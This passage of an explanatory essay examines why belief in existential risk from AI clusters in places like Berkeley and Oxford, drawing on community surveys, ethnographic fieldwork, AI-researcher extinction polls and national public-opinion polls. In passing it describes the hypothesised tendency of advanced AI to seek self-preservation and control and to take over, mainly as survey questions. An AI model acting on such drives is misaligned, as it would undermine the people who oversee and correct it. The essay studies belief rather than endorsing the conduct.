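| Country | Share of 2024 effective altruism respondents | Share of world population | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 4.2% | 8 |
| Britain | 13.5% | 0.85% | 16 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 0.22% | 26 |
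| Estonia | 1.9% | 0.017% | about 110 |

Relative to its population, the United States is about as well represented as Germany and far less well represented than the Netherlands. Estonia's figure rests on a few dozen people, and an energetic organiser in a small country can persuade nearly every member of a local group to respond. Some small countries have gone from the top ten one year to no respondents the next. The Dutch figure is more reliable. The Dutch speak excellent English, and most writing on effective altruism is in English, so the figure fits the idea that the movement spread through its writing to people who could read it. The figure doesn't rule out an explanation based on stories or religion, because the Netherlands shares most of its stories and religious traditions with Britain and the United States.

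### Why counts cannot separate movers from converts

The main weakness of all these numbers is that they don't show when people came to hold their beliefs. The survey of effective altruists gives a hint, because the 2024 edition included, for the first time, a question about respondents' country of origin. In Britain 34% of respondents came from another country, about twice the share of immigrants in the British population. In Switzerland 62% did, while almost all respondents in Poland were Polish. So some people in the British cluster moved there, as the selection explanation predicts.

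In the United States only 12% came from abroad, slightly less than the share of immigrants in the general population. This does not rule out selection in the Bay Area, because the figure excludes people who moved within the country, such as a student who went from Ohio to Berkeley. The British figure does not prove selection either, because the data do not distinguish a German who came to London to join effective altruists from one who came to work in a bank and met them there.

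LessWrong's survey had the same problem with a smaller question. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley group, runs workshops on reasoning. Of the respondents who had attended one, 37% were very comfortable with a technique taught there, compared with 11% of the others, though only 19 attendees answered the question. A reader asked whether the workshops had made people comfortable with the technique or had attracted people who already were. The organiser said they did not know how to tell, and compared it to counting push-ups in a push-up club.

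People who heard the argument about AI and dismissed it rarely fill in these surveys, and people who left the movement probably respond less often than those who stayed. Without their answers, nobody can work out what share of people who hear the argument come to believe it. Researchers who spend time in these communities can at least watch people join and ask them why.

### The fieldworkers and what they could see

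Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, did some of the earliest fieldwork for his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He spent time at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics institute in Pittsburgh and among transhumanists in the virtual world Second Life, and he read popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. There was not yet much of an organised movement concerned with extinction risk from AI, and most of his subjects looked forward to what machines would bring.

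The anthropologist Beth Singler compared hope and fear about AI. In March 2016 she attended a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university and joined a discussion group there for newcomers. She also followed conversations on LessWrong without taking part. The society behind the conference had 681 members in its Facebook group, but Singler saw closer to 60 active ones. They were mostly young white men studying philosophy or the sciences, and the organisers came mainly from German-speaking countries and Britain. She kept the speakers and the society anonymous, which protected them but makes her account hard to check.

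Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024) that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the movement's web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, mentions a companion project on how people who work on alignment spend their time.

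Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that the team began by looking at the FTX fund. Researchers who start from a list of grants are likely to find that money matters. Ahmed is also a critic of the movement, and said that universities and governments "so quickly fell for this hype". The team's description may still be accurate, but they chose not to examine rival communities in depth. Their work can therefore show that AI safety has tight networks and its own jargon, but not that it has more of either than, say, AI ethics or string theory.

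Jasmine Sun, who lives in San Francisco, has the best access to the companies. She told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she had interviewed researchers at leading laboratories, some of them friends and others strangers, about how they thought AI would affect the world. The interviews were off the record and lasted about an hour each. She heard that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone was "not an uncommon belief" among them, and nearly all struggled to advise an ordinary 17-year-old about the future. Her reporting is valuable because employees may say things in private that they would not say in public. But readers can't use it to estimate how common a view is, because she didn't draw a sample and they can't see the interviews.

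### How people join and why they stay

People usually seem to find these communities through reading. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 22% of respondents had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. Another 17% came from the blog Astral Codex Ten or its predecessor, and 13% through a friend. About four in ten had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Ahmed described a similar canon among AI safety recruits, who read *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism. Many had studied computer science, mathematics or physics, and some had studied philosophy.

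Anyone with an internet connection can read these works, so they help to explain why there are members in Tallinn or Amsterdam better than why members cluster in Berkeley. It is also unclear how far the arguments themselves persuaded people. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, written from inside the movement, warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and come to believe the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may notice their confusion and accept the conclusions anyway.

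After the reading, organisations offer newcomers a path into the work. Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path through an imaginary computer science student, who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides on a career reducing risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. She also reads research on the community's forums in her spare time. People can take these steps in real life. Career advisers and fellowships can direct them towards the field, and prizes reward those who produce work for it. One group that began in 2022 by training people in AI safety started making grants in 2026, so it can now pay newcomers as well as teach them.

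Physical closeness matters more for the committed core than for everyone else. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, described people in AI who live together, read the same books and go to the same parties. Sun agreed that this insularity had consequences. She said many of her acquaintances look forward to a life of leisure on a state income and don't realise that most Americans want to work. Yet 65% of LessWrong respondents had never attended one of the site's meetups. Shared houses and offices may strengthen a belief or keep people from drifting away, but most of these respondents evidently became involved without them.

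The fieldwork gives some support to the charge that members defer to a few thinkers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws from Ahmed's study a concern about intellectual monoculture and a fairly small group's influence over policy. People inside the movement have similar worries. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field, and the mistakes they named included insularity, a lack of independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical arguments.

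The same interviews are also evidence that people in these communities don't all believe the same thing. Many of the 17 held the traditional view that the main threat is a misaligned AI taking over, but the author met more opposition to it than expected. Some worried more about inequality, or about people gradually losing influence. The sample was small and left out some important organisations. Still, if people believed mainly out of deference, experts who had spent years near the famous names should agree with them more than these did.

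Careers can also keep people in these communities. About 13% of LessWrong respondents had found a job or an employee through the community. One person in the field, writing on a forum about why people burn out, described feeling unable to leave. They wrote that technical safety work had one big hub in the Bay Area, a smaller one in Britain and a few university laboratories elsewhere. They had tried to return to research on forecasting and psychology, but found it hard to get away from AI. A researcher in that position has a reason to avoid concluding that the danger was overblown, whatever first persuaded them of it.

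Most of the money, though, goes to people for building AI. A friend of Sun's in a doctoral programme at Berkeley told her that about half the cohort had decided to finish early to join AI laboratories, and that some had chosen their dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. Sun also thinks executives who care little about safety may pretend to care, because they cannot otherwise recruit the best researchers. If she is right, many of those researchers cared about safety before they were hired, which fits the selection explanation better than the view that companies invented the worry to sell products.

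### The comparison with religion

Geraci argues that AI enthusiasts have adopted the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which people feel alienated from a corrupt world until a final intervention brings a perfect new one, where the righteous live in purified bodies. In the AI version, superintelligence replaces God, and uploading a mind to a computer replaces resurrection. Grba repeats an old jibe that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks".

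Singler found the pattern at the conference, where speakers promised an end to suffering and a future among the stars. Their search for a single rule behind all ethics sounded to her like theology. On LessWrong she focused on Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist but did not help create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and wrote that the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage". Singler compares the Basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. She also likens the Giving What We Can pledge to a secular tithe.

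The Basilisk is awkward evidence about belief in extinction risk. Anyone who took it seriously would have a reason to build superintelligence sooner, whereas the argument from misalignment is a reason to delay it. The episode may show how anxious some members were, but it became famous because it was bizarre, so it's a poor guide to what most of them believed.

When Singler suggested to the newcomers' group that its ideas sounded religious, people there strongly denied it. On LessWrong, though, some members noticed the resemblance to Pascal's wager themselves, and others said the Basilisk reminded them of Sunday school. Yudkowsky had responded to the broader charge in a 2007 essay, *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*. He argued that any group with an unusual goal, whether good or silly, will drift towards cultish behaviour unless its members resist it.

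The resemblance is also weaker for people who fear AI than for those who long for it. In Geraci's pattern the righteous are saved, but a misaligned AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who warned about it. Singler answers that prophecy has always included warnings meant to change behaviour, and that fearful and hopeful visions of AI both call people to act. That is true, but it applies equally to almost any urgent warning, such as a doctor's campaign against smoking, so the comparison cannot explain why the warning about AI took hold where it did.

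In the 2024 survey of LessWrong members, 78% were atheists, but 63% had grown up in families that believed in God, at least half-heartedly. A critic might say that members replaced belief in a last judgement with belief in an AI catastrophe. Members might answer that they have already shown they can give up a belief they were raised with. A better test would be whether people from strongly apocalyptic churches are more worried about AI than equally well-informed people from other homes. If they are not, the resemblance between the two beliefs is probably superficial.

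Singler also offers an explanation that has little to do with Christianity. She adapts the anthropologist Mary Douglas's idea that dirt disturbs people because it is matter out of place, and suggests that AI frightens people because it looks like "mind out of place". If so, people should feel uneasy wherever machines seem to think, including in Osaka. Her idea would explain why AI can be frightening at all, but something else would have to explain why belief in existential risk from AI is concentrated in a few places.

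### The Bay Area's other camps

Sun reports that "doomer", a label for people who worry about AI, has become the lowest-status label in much of Silicon Valley, especially among investors and start-up founders, and less so inside the leading laboratories. Many of these investors and founders believe that only technology has ever made people better off, so they see anyone who wants to slow it down as an enemy of progress. The most committed call themselves effective accelerationists. Sun also describes a fashion for "vice signalling", in which companies advertise what others would be ashamed of. The start-up Mechanize, for example, says it will automate all human labour.

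A smaller group is relaxed about the prospect of humans giving way to machines, which worries AI safety researchers. At a conference workshop, one well-known figure told Sun that he was less concerned about what would happen to people than about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", where the monkeys were humans. Sun thinks such views are rare in the laboratories but has heard them from influential people. Some of the disagreement in the Bay Area is therefore about values, although the study of podcast guests found that values were a minor source of disagreement over existential risk. Those guests spoke on the record, and people may be more reluctant to say in public that humans should give way to machines.

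Researchers in AI ethics oppose both the accelerationists and the people who fear extinction. They study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests based on mistaken face recognition matches. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known, took her doctorate at Stanford and helped to lead Google's ethical AI team until 2020. She and Émile Torres group the ideologies of both camps under the name TESCREAL, including longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. They are right that the camps have common intellectual origins, as Yudkowsky's change of mind shows, but this doesn't mean that their members agree today.

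Some critics object to who decides which dangers matter. *Whose Safety?* criticizes AI companies for writing their own frameworks for catastrophic risk without consulting the communities their systems already affect, and for leaving racial harms out of the rules for when a company must act. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of the First Monday issue that carried Ahmed's paper argue that a small group of rich industrialists limits what researchers can say in mainstream computer science. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work mostly within their own fields, with few links between them.

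Accelerationists and safety researchers both believe that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful. Many AI ethics researchers doubt that as well. This expectation may set much of the Bay Area's AI industry apart from other places more than the fear of extinction does. An investor who expects superintelligence to cure every disease and a researcher who expects it to kill everyone would both puzzle an engineer who thinks of AI as a better kind of software.

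Living near people who hold this belief is not enough to persuade someone of it. Ahmed did her doctorate at Berkeley, where by her account she mixed with people from the AI safety community for years, and she became one of its critics. She came to the subject through the social effects of technology, while many of the recruits she describes came from computer science and mathematics. Any survey of newcomers' beliefs should therefore also record their discipline and what they had read.

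## What AI researchers in different places believe

Few of the world's AI researchers belong to the communities in Berkeley, Oxford and London. If belief in existential risk depended on belonging to them, it should be rare among other researchers. It should be rarer still among those who grew up in Asia if Asian traditions made people calm about machines. Surveys support the first prediction only for some wordings of the question, and they do not support the second.

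### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the first. The team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

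The combined forecast was a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years. For researchers who took their first degree in Asia, the figure was 30 years, and for those who took it in North America, it was 74. For China and the United States, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Seniority and number of citations made little difference to the forecasts.

If researchers from Asia are calmer about AI, it isn't because they think powerful machines are far away. Grouping researchers by where they took their first degree is useful because it roughly shows where they grew up, and many in the Asian group had since moved abroad. Childhood stories and religion should influence them wherever they live now, while a network of people can influence them only after they meet it.

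However, the gap is less certain than it looks. The same team also asked when machines would be able to take over particular jobs. The table shows how many years from 2016 respondents thought it would take to reach a 50% chance of this.

| Job | First degree in Asia | First degree in Europe | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
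| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| Every job | 104 | 131 | 169 |

The groups barely differed on when machines would be able to do a truck driver's job, and the Europeans expected machines to take over AI research soonest. The Asian group expected machines to be able to do every job five years before they could do an AI researcher's, which is contradictory because AI research is itself a job. People evidently give imprecise answers about events a century away.

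The order of the regions has been more consistent than the exact figures. In 2022 and 2023, researchers educated in Asia again expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those educated in North America. In 2023 they expected it 11 years earlier than researchers educated in all other regions combined. But the wording of the question affected forecasts more than region did that year. Respondents asked to name the year when the odds would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while those asked to give odds for fixed dates put it 34 years away.

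### Extinction estimates in 2023

The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading conferences and journals in 2022, and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. They got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

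Each respondent estimated the probability of one of three versions of a catastrophe, chosen at random. In the broadest version, future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. When the question covered only the next 100 years, the median was also 5%. When the question specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%.

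That last result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be likelier than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The 5% is therefore best treated as a rough figure.

The team also found that the median estimate was 10% among researchers with a first degree from Asia, and 5% among those with one from Europe or North America. If inherited stories or religion made Asian researchers calm, their median should be the lower of the two.

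But the difference may not be very robust. Every respondent also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in every region. The median for an "extremely good" outcome was 15% among researchers educated in Asia and 10% elsewhere. Researchers educated in Asia seem to have been at least as worried as their Western colleagues and somewhat more hopeful.

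This is the best evidence so far against a cultural explanation, but it has two large gaps. "Asia" combines Japan with China, India and South Korea, so the average could hide a Japanese minority who are less worried. The respondents also publish in English at international conferences, and may have more in common with colleagues in California than with an engineer in Nagoya who publishes in Japanese.

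### How much weight the 5% can bear

AI Impacts is part of the network whose beliefs are in question. It is based in Berkeley, Open Philanthropy paid for its 2023 survey, and several of the 2016 paper's authors worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of AI Impacts' ties to effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, conceded that such criticism is hard to prevent, but said she had written at length on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct.

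Grace's better defence is in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, published in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people didn't know that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance when it did. Only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than people. The median was still 5% among respondents who had at most discussed the subject a few times, so enthusiasts didn't produce the headline figure, though they may have been more willing to take part.

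A more serious doubt is whether people can put a sensible number on something so unlike their experience. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. That seems right for people who have a figure in mind, but people who have never considered the question may not have one, and may be influenced by whatever numbers they see.

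The 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists several other groups that have also given lower numbers. In a 2019 survey, 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences as the 2016 respondents gave a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38%. The superforecasters knew less about AI but more about forecasting, and it isn't obvious which kind of knowledge matters more here.

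### The worry researchers put first

The finding that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry comes from the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. They emailed 99,516 randomly selected authors who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the final data cover 4.3%. AI Impacts achieved a considerably better response rate of 15%.

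O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as people with special access to the future. That objection has some force, though Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting. O'Donovan and colleagues further argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This is less fair, because about half of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

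The two surveys therefore agree more than their headlines suggest, since respondents named their top worry in one and estimated a probability in the other. Still, if a researcher really believed that AI had a one in twenty chance of ending humanity, most other dangers should seem small by comparison. Respondents may worry more about other dangers because they think the catastrophe is far off, prefer to focus on things they can influence, or don't take their own numbers very literally.

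The 3% figure also depends on how the team divided the categories. Besides existential risk, at 3.4% before rounding, the team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The five add up to 12%, more than malicious use, the largest single category at 10.6%. That total is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories and some of these answers had little to do with extinction. Merging categories would also raise the share for other concerns, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

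The respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. O'Donovan and colleagues don't break down worries by country, but they found no substantial difference between researchers in Britain and the rest on any major issue. If living near Oxford's and London's institutes changed what ordinary researchers think, some difference might have appeared. But the comparison covers the whole of Britain, and most British AI researchers may never have met anyone from those institutes.

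None of these surveys gives separate extinction estimates for China or Japan. The London survey was available only in English, and the authors invited to take part had published in English. A useful comparison would ask the same question in Chinese, Japanese and English, and would include researchers who publish mainly in their own countries as well as those who publish abroad.

### Universities and companies

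If being near the technology produces worry, researchers in companies, where the strongest models are built, should be more worried than those in universities. These surveys offer a rough test of this. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, both groups gave a median of 5%. Karanam, who sorted the London survey's answers and wrote *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the same share of each group named existential risk. Company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI.

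However, "industry" includes both people who build recommendation systems for shops and those who train frontier models. Company researchers were also only 61% as likely as the average invited researcher to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The surveys make it unlikely that a company job alone makes people fear extinction, but they provide little evidence about the small group who see the strongest models before release.

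### What researchers know about the arguments

Researchers who are not worried about extinction risk may have considered the argument for it and rejected it, or they may never have encountered it in detail. To find out which, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of the two conferences AI Impacts used for its 2016 survey.

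Field asked respondents about terms including instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. This tendency is a central step in the argument from misalignment. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. In the abstract, Field describes the 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which understates researchers' familiarity with the term. A third had little or no familiarity even with the alignment problem.

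Some of this unfamiliarity is ordinary specialisation. About 41% of the researchers were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, an established tool in machine learning. Researchers can also accept or reject an argument without knowing its technical name. Although most didn't know the term for it, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

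Respondents who knew more AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was -0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

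Even this weak correlation may overstate the effect of knowledge, because the sample included up to ten AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work. They know the terms from their work, and they were much more worried than the other groups. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. A few people like this could produce much of the correlation.

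Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but some respondents' written comments show that they understood at least part of the case and thought it was wrong. One argued that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Another objected to forecasts that extend a line on a graph, pointing out that the same method applied to Moore's law would eventually predict impossibly small transistors.

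### Groups selected for concern

People who have chosen to spend time on the subject give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. The question didn't specify AI as the cause, so these estimates may include some risk from nuclear war or engineered diseases.

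One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, given them memos by prominent believers to read, and then presented the poll as what leaders in the field think. An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk would attract people who take it seriously, but thought many had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. The invitation list matters more than the memos, because people who think AI can't become dangerous seldom make a career of preventing that. A poll of people who do will exclude most sceptics, even if the organisers run it fairly.

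The audience at a public event at Harvard gave still higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. The researchers adapted AI Impacts' question but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have raised the answers. They attribute part of the difference to who chose to attend.

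The Harvard audience's median estimate was about twice that of the summit's professionals, who had presumably read far more about the subject. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but if every extra hour of study increased concern, the professionals should have given much higher estimates than the audience. People interested enough to attend an evening event seem to have very high estimates already.

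### Whether familiarity produces concern

AI Impacts' 2023 data show the same pattern as Field's in a much larger sample. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret such differences. Thinking about a topic presumably improves people's judgement of it, but people may also think about a topic because it already worries them.

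The paper also reports a much larger difference, but two of its tables contradict each other. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, the median answer to the same question is 5% for both groups. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median can't be 5%, so at least one of the tables must be wrong.

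Field's survey included a small experiment that could in principle separate cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology: one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on alignment; one by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result suggests that a few minutes' reading rarely changes anyone's mind, though we can infer little from it about the effect of a year of study.

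Reading about AI's dangers and fearing them may also have a common cause, which is the expectation that machines will match people. Someone who expects this has a reason to do both, so the two would go together even if neither caused the other. In the London survey, 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. If this expectation is the main explanation, teaching sceptics the vocabulary would change few minds, and new evidence of what AI can do would change more. Hinton and Bengio, who changed their minds after seeing the new language models, fit this explanation better than one based on reading.

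A better experiment would randomly admit half the applicants to a long course on AI safety for researchers, then survey all of them a year later. The course would need to teach the best objections as well as the case for worry, or the experiment would measure persuasion more than understanding. Applicants are already curious, so the results might not apply to researchers who would never sign up. But if those admitted ended the year no more worried than those turned away, it would be hard to argue that most sceptics just haven't read enough.

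## What publics in different countries say about AI

Pollsters have asked ordinary people the same questions about AI in dozens of countries, including Japan, for which the surveys of researchers give no separate figures on extinction. Almost all the questions are about AI products or AI in daily life, so the polls are better evidence about general unease than about belief in existential risk.

### Nervous and excited publics

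The polling company Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022. For the 2026 edition, it interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries. A local version of that edition appeared as Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Ipsos asked respondents whether they agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous and, separately, whether they agreed that these made them excited. They could agree with both statements or neither.

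On average, 50% of respondents were nervous about AI, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. The figure was 67% in Canada, 64% in the United States and 62% in Britain. It was lower in South Korea and China (40% each), Poland (37%), Japan (31%) and Israel (30%). In China 83% were excited about AI, compared with 47% in Japan, 33% in the United States and 29% in Britain.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It covered 25 countries, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States and 5,023 in it. Respondents had to choose whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table compares the two surveys for seven countries.

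| Country | Nervous (Ipsos, 2026) | More concerned (Pew, 2025) | Equally both (Pew, 2025) | More excited (Pew, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67% | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| United States | 64% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Britain | 62% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| South Korea | 40% | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| Poland | 37% | 37% | 42% | 15% |
| Japan | 31% | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Israel | 30% | 21% | 34% | 29% |

Japan is among the calmer countries in both the Ipsos and Pew surveys. Poles were almost as calm as the Japanese on Ipsos's question but almost as worried as the British on Pew's. Germany's answers to Pew nearly match Japan's, with 29% more concerned than excited, 53% equally concerned and excited, and 17% more excited than concerned.

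### Testing the cultural explanation

Israel is no more worried about AI than Japan in either survey, and Germany is hardly more worried in Pew's, though neither country has a Shinto or Buddhist tradition. If those traditions explained Japan's calm, both countries should be more worried than Japan. Countries may be calm for different reasons, perhaps Shinto in Japan and a large technology industry in Israel. But Japan's low figure is then very little evidence for the influence of Shinto, because other countries have similar figures without it.

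Opinion about AI in the rest of Asia doesn't divide neatly by religion either. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, uses the 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries. People in mostly Buddhist Thailand were more excited than nervous about AI products, as were people in mostly Muslim Indonesia and Malaysia. Indians were both nervous and excited. The share who were nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country, while the share who were excited rose by two. India's religions and traditional stories can't have changed much in a year, so something else must have caused the rise in nervousness.

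Nervousness about AI is high across the English-speaking world, not only near the movement's centres. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups Canada, Australia and Britain with the United States as more nervous and less excited than other countries. Canadians are slightly more nervous than Americans, though the movement's organisations are mostly in California and England. Concern is also high in some countries where English is not the main language, so shared films and news in English may not fully explain the pattern. In Pew's survey, 50% of Italians, 48% of Brazilians and 47% of Greeks were more concerned than excited, level with Americans and Australians and well ahead of the British.

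Differences within a country can also be larger than differences between countries. Poushter and colleagues found that 59% of people aged 50 or over in Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. This 41-point gap is wider than the one between the United States and South Korea, the most and least concerned of the 25 countries. Older and younger Greeks have seen different films, but they share a language, a church and legends. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned.

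In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The nearness explanation would predict the opposite if it applied to the public, although reading about AI or using a chatbot is very different from testing an unreleased model.

East Asians were less worried about AI than North Americans even before ChatGPT was released. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), cite an analysis of the 2019 World Risk Poll in which 47% of North Americans worried that AI would be harmful, against 25% of South East Asians and 11% of East Asians. Gallup carried out the poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity.

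The charity repeated the poll in 2021 with 125,000 people in 121 countries, asking whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 57% of people in Eastern Asia said it would mostly help and 13% that it would mostly harm, compared with 39% and 28% worldwide. Distrust was greatest in poorer regions, where it probably did not come from forums in Berkeley. In Tanzania 62% expected mostly harm, as did 57% in both Kenya and Uganda.

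The charity's explanation is that people trust AI more when they have more contact with digital technology. Of people with internet access, 44% thought AI would mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. That may well explain some of the gap between Kenya and Japan. It explains much less of the gap between Japan and North America, where people had plenty of contact with technology in 2019 but nearly half expected harm.

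### Whether the Japanese are calm or pessimistic

Lloyd's Register Foundation names Japan among the countries with a positive outlook on AI, but *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published by the Tokyo-based Sasakawa Peace Foundation in March 2026, calls Japanese opinion strikingly pessimistic. The paper uses similar data, from Ipsos' 2024 survey, which included about 1,000 people in Japan. It finds Japanese opinion closer to that in several Western countries than to that in China or, on some points, South Korea. Few Japanese respondents expected AI to improve their own lives or society in the next three to five years.

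The article gives three possible causes of Japanese pessimism about AI. The first is a bleak economic outlook, which makes people think of lost jobs before gains. The second is low trust in government, business and the media, which people may extend to the technology these institutions promote. The third is that Japan uses AI relatively little. About 19% of Japanese employees used it at work, compared with 30% to 55% in other countries with comparable OECD data, and around 40% of people who didn't use AI said it was not necessary in their lives. According to the article, pessimism may itself keep people from using AI.

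These causes might explain why Japanese people expect little from AI, but not why so few are nervous about it. Ipsos attributes Americans' negative views to much the same causes, distrust and a belief that the economy favours the rich. If these make 64% of Americans nervous, they should have a similar effect in Japan, where the figure is 31%. Low use might explain both findings better, since people who have no use for a product may feel neither hope nor fear about it. However, low chatbot use can't explain why East Asia was calm in 2019, before anyone had ChatGPT.

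Ignorance is not a good explanation either. In Pew's survey, 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in any of the 25 countries and six percentage points above the American share. Among Japanese adults under 35, the figure was 77%.

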